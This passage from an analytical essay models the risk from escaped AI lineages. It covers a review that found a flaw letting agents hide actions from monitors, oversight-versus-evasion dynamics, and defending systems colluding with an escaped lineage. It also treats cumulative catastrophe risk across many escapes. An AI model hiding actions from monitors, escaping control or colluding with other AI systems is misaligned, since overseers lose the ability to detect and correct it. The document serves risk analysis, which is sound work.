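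Outside reviewers can help find flaws in a developer's safeguards. In a trial review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. In such a review, as in Davidson's test, people look for things the developer and its AI failed to report.

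### A race between oversight and evasion

EleutherAI has modelled whether developers can keep finding and correcting such faults as AI does more of the work of building new AI. It divides this work into cooperative work, which helps keep the new AI under oversight, and uncooperative work, which makes the new AI harder to oversee or correct. Even cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative behaviour by accident.

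Let *m* be the accumulated methods for finding and correcting misbehaviour, and *e* the accumulated ways it can go unnoticed. Oversight then covers a fraction *m*/(*m* + *e*) of the misbehaviour. Cooperative systems and people add to *m*, while uncooperative systems add to *e*. Growth in automation also adds to *e*, because larger and more complicated systems are harder to watch.

EleutherAI's central estimate is that oversight now detects half of all misbehaviour. Since developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of tasks, the true rate would be about 5%. Because corrections take time, developers have corrected only about 28% of all misbehaviour. In the model's projection from there, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high-risk. It passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI begins contributing as much as people do to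 AI development.

Tripling the investment in monitoring would keep the share below 10%, and so would correcting known faults about six times as fast. But even extremely fast correction would, on its own, leave the share at about 8%, because developers can correct only the faults they have noticed.

The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. EleutherAI assumes that all misbehaviour can spread to later systems, which it says is not true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could spread this way, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The model also leaves out any change in policy, although a visible rise in misbehaviour might persuade developers to move resources to safety.

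Its finding about warning signs is a bigger problem for the argument that later escapes matter less. The uncooperative share stays low in 35% of the simulated futures. It stays low in 60% of those where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI's contribution equals people's, and in 29% of those where it is higher. But for every future in which the share stays low, there is one in which it doesn't, and observed misbehaviour in the two never differs by more than two percentage points. Defenders could therefore see little misbehaviour while losing control of the systems they plan to use against a lineage.

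EleutherAI measures behaviour task by task, so an uncooperative share of 25% does not necessarily mean that a quarter of the defence is lost. If the failures are scattered, a second system may catch many of them. They are most dangerous when they cluster in a few important jobs, such as deciding which security alerts people see. One corrupted monitor in that job could hide a lineage that thousands of honest systems would otherwise have found.

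### What a lineage could offer

A defending system with goals of its own might also decide to help the lineage. Davidson thinks people are better placed to make deals with such a system than another AI is. People can use courts and other institutions to make promises they intend to keep, whereas an AI plotting to seize power is openly prepared to lie and break the law. He notes that the victors of revolutions often turn on one another for this reason. An offer would not need everyone's agreement, and an AI that gained little from extra resources might accept a modest share.

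Even if a large, credible offer could prevent a takeover, Finnveden thinks it less than 50% likely that people would make one in time. He also expects AI systems to look for arrangements that leave each of them with bargaining power after a takeover, so they would not have to rely on promises. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, rejected deals with AI altogether, arguing that people could not enforce an agreement with a superintelligence and that it would betray them once they were no longer useful.

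An escaped lineage is poorly placed to win over a defending system. It has few chips, it can keep its promises only after a victory that may never come, and a defending system that betrays it could expect an immediate reward. Cooperation is more likely if the two systems already want the same thing, because then they don't need a deal. A developer takes this risk when it sends copies of a model to hunt an escaped copy of the same model.

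Defenders can reduce the risk by using models from other developers, or older ones with a longer record. EleutherAI similarly suggests that companies could rely on older, better-tested systems for AI development instead of their newest. Such a model would trail the lineage by months, and Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how much a lag matters. A trustworthy model six months behind may be good enough to search logs and shut down servers, but it may not be able to anticipate an attack that only the newest model could devise.

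## From the risk of one escape to the risk of many

Even if the risk from each escape falls over time, every new escape adds to the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe. That chance could level off or approach certainty, depending on how quickly the risk from each escape falls and how many escapes there are.

### Adding up the risks

Let *p*₁ be the risk of the first escape, *p*₂ the risk of the second, and so on. If the escapes are independent, the probability that none of them ends in catastrophe is

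*S* = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

and the total risk is 1 − *S*. When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost equal to e^(−*p*), so *S* is roughly e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If that sum grows without limit, *S* shrinks to zero and a catastrophe is certain in the end. If the sum is finite and no single *p* equals 1, total risk stays below certainty however many escapes there are.

The table shows the total risk in three invented cases, each with one escape a year.

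| Risk of each year's escape | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | certain |
| 1% divided by the year number | 3% | 5% | 7% | certain |
| 1%, halving every year | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Dividing a 1% risk by the year number gives annual risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on. These fall towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The total risk of catastrophe therefore approaches 100%, but it would take about 7 × 10^29 years to reach even 50%. A finite sum can still mean a high risk. If the annual risk started at 50% and halved every year, the total risk would be 71%, nearly all of it from the first few years. For most decisions, the sum over the next few decades matters more than whether the sum over all years is finite.

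The fixed-model claim can be true of every model without making the total risk small. Suppose developers train one new model a year, an escape of a new model has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, and this chance halves with each year of the model's age. If every model trained so far escapes once a year, the yearly risk rises from 1% to nearly 2% and stays there, because a new model is added each year as the older ones become safer. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 86%.

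### More escapes, each less dangerous

If the number of escapes grows by 50% a year while the risk per escape falls by 30% a year, yearly risk rises by 5% a year (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). If the risk per escape falls by 40% a year instead, yearly risk falls by 10% a year (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90).

This small difference has a large effect over time. If the first year has one escape with a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk after 50 years is about 88% in the rising case and less than 10% in the shrinking one. By the twentieth year of the rising case, there are about 2,200 escapes a year, each with a risk of about 1 in 88,000. Each escape adds very little danger, but together they bring the yearly risk to about 2.5%, two and a half times what it was at the start.

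If the number of escapes grows by 50% a year, the risk per escape has to fall by a third each year to keep the total risk constant. There is no known full escape to measure, so nobody can say whether the total risk is rising or falling.

### Lineages that die out but keep arriving

Escapes can also accumulate when every lineage is below the growth threshold and eventually dies out. Cadotte, an independent researcher, sets out the mathematics in a preprint from November 2026. Let *U*(*t*) be the number of unauthorised copies in generation *t*. Each leaves *b* copies in the next generation on average, where *b* is less than 1, and *F*(*t*) new ones arrive from outside. Then

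*U*(*t* + 1) = *bU*(*t*) + *F*(*t*).

A new arrival and its descendants contribute 1 + *b* + *b*² + …, or 1/(1 − *b*), copies when the number running is summed over all generations. If *b* is 0.8, the sum is five. With ten arrivals per generation, the population settles at about 50, so some copies are always running even though each lineage eventually dies out.

If the new copies come from an authorised population that is itself growing, the escaped population grows with it. For example, suppose the authorised population grows by 10% per generation and produces one escaped copy per hundred members each generation. If *b* is 0.8, Cadotte's formula implies that the escaped population settles at about 3.3% of the authorised one and then grows at the same rate.

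The total number of escaped copies across all generations is finite only if the total number of arrivals is finite. This is the same condition that the survival formula places on *p*. If each running copy has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of causing a catastrophe, a steady population of 50 with week-long generations produces a risk of about 0.26% a year, or 23% over a century.

Defenders could halve the population of 50 by halving the number of arrivals, or by finding copies quickly enough to cut *b* from 0.8 to 0.6. But if arrivals continue at a steady rate, the total grows without limit however quickly defenders find copies, because each new copy runs for at least one generation. Keeping the total finite requires the rate of escapes to fall over time.

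Arrivals could also push a population over the growth threshold. In the example from Crawley and Tanaka's model, a collaborating population needs about 463 units to grow. Below that size, its net loss is never more than about 2.4 units per interval. An additional calculation shows that if three new units arrived in each interval and joined the others, the population would pass 463 after about 450 intervals. This assumes that units from separate escapes can find one another, as OpenAI's agents did in Artifactory.

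The mathematics of populations sustained by newcomers is well established, so the lack of peer review matters less for this result than for its application to AI, where *b* and *F* are unknown. The simple version also assumes *b* is fixed, although defenders might learn from each escape and remove the next lineage faster. The result describes averages, so it doesn't rule out rare large outbreaks. A population that averages 50 copies could have up to a 5% chance of containing 1,000 or more.

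### When one escape changes the odds of another

The survival formula treats escapes as independent. If they aren't, the formula still works as long as each *p* is the risk given everything that happened before, but then nobody can estimate *p* by studying one escape in isolation.

One reason is that a lineage might lie dormant for years and act long after its original escape has been forgotten. Cadotte mentions a similar problem in medicine, where chemotherapy shrinks a tumour but drug-tolerant cells survive and cause a relapse. Suppose there is one escape a year, and each has a 1% chance of leaving a hidden remnant. If a remnant has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year, including the year of its escape, the chance of a catastrophe over a century is about 31%. Counting only catastrophes that happen in the same year as the escape would give 1%.

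Better defences would reduce this risk if the remnant did not change. If its yearly chance halved with each year of its age, the total would be only about 2%. But a remnant that occasionally reactivated to install the latest open model might keep its yearly chance from falling. It could also wait until an event such as a war or a long power failure distracted defenders, and several remnants might choose the same moment.

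Early weakness may also be a poor predictor of a lineage's later success. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors and notes that less successful descendants could be a necessary step towards long-term success. In that model, people decide how much computing power each system gets, so it is only indirect evidence about escaped lineages.

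When lineages help each other, the success of one escape also depends on another. In Cadotte's example, each of two lineages shrinks by 25% per generation when alone, perhaps because one has stolen credentials but no chips and the other has chips but no credentials. Each reproduces faster when the other is larger. If one unit in the model stands for 1,000 copies, two lineages that each start with 1,000 copies grow to a combined total of about 127,600 after 15 generations. Either one alone would shrink to 13.

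Whether two escaped lineages grow or die out can depend on how far apart they escape. Under the same rules, two lineages of equal size both grow if they start above 500 copies each and both die out if they start below that. In an additional calculation where each starts at 600 copies, both grow if the second escapes one generation after the first. If the second escapes two generations later, the first has shrunk too far to help, and both die out. Cleaning up after one escape therefore lowers the risk from the next.

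The order of good and bad luck matters too. Cadotte describes a population that roughly doubles or halves in each generation, with equal odds, and asks how likely it is to triple within two generations. The chance is 50% if luck always repeats, 25% if each generation's luck is independent, and zero if luck always alternates. The odds in any single generation are the same in all three cases, so measuring them would not show which case applies.

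A flaw shared by many systems can lower or raise the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose there are 100 escapes, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. But if all 100 escaped AIs would need the same flaw in the world's defences, and there is a 1% chance that this flaw exists, the total risk is only 1%, because they would all succeed or all fail. A long record of harmless escapes would then be weak evidence about what happens when a new flaw appears.

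A shared flaw is more dangerous when it lets many systems out at once. A weakness in widely used software, like the one OpenAI's agents found in Brotli, might lead to escapes from several developers in the same week, and could also disable some of the defending systems. Suppose each year has a 10% chance of ten escapes at once and otherwise has none. The average is still one a year. If each escape has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk over a century is 62%, almost the same as before. If ten escapes at once overloaded the defenders and raised the risk from each escape to 5%, the total would be 98%.

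### Growth, wealth and catastrophic risk

Economists have studied whether risk could fall fast enough for a civilisation to survive, though mostly for technology in general. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. As with escapes, survival is possible only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future time.

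In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If progress stops, the yearly risk stays constant and a catastrophe eventually happens. Faster progress gets a society through the dangerous levels sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth can raise the risk in each year and still reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. With invented numbers, 50 years at a risk of 0.2% a year give a total risk of 9.5%, while 20 years at 0.4% give 7.7%.

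That model doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk:

hazard rate = δ*A*^α *x*^β.

*A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and δ sets the overall scale of the risk. Because α is above zero, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and spent all its growth on safety could reduce the risk.

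A poor society gives up little consumption for safety because its people badly need it. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they accept larger sacrifices for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and survival is possible only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, like a risk of 1% divided by the year number, and the probability of catastrophe approaches 100% over time.

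In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and the risk today is about 0.1% a year. The risk begins to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. The risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% of its value each year, so it takes some 170 years to halve. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

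Applied to escapes, the model suggests that risk could fall even if AI doesn't favour defence. A richer society might pay for air filters, spare transformers and inspections of data centres even if each new AI model was more dangerous than the last. This would partly answer Yudkowsky's doubt that societies build defences in time, but it assumes that governments weigh safety against consumption correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could also prevent the decline in risk. It adds that if a transformative AI's values are locked in before the danger is recognised, the AI might underestimate the risk and take no measures against it.

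The case for faster growth also assumes that all technologies that affect risk speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. The acceleration raises the total risk from finite to infinite, so a catastrophe that might have been avoided becomes certain. AI development could follow this pattern if models improved faster but companies took as long as ever to install patches.

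The effect of speed also depends on where the risk comes from. The economist Charles Jones has a model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "Russian roulette", in which developing each new technology carries a fixed risk. In this model, going faster only brings the same risks forward, while stopping avoids the ones still to come. Under other assumptions, faster development raises or lowers the total risk. Defences take time to build, which is a reason to expect faster development to increase the risk of escapes.

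Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, provided that some risky technology already exists. Aschenbrenner's original draft included the bleaker possibility that a catastrophe is eventually unavoidable if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and research quickly yields less.

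Escapes combine both kinds of risk. A hidden lineage remains dangerous even if nobody trains another model, and each new model is another chance for an escape. Suppose that hidden lineages pose a risk of 0.1% a year and that the next model would add 1%. A two-year pause in training would add about 0.2% of risk from the hidden lineages. If defenders used the time to halve the next model's risk, the pause would remove 0.5%, so the total risk would fall. If hidden lineages posed a risk of 0.5% a year instead, the same pause would add about 1% and the total risk would rise, unless defenders also used the time to find them.
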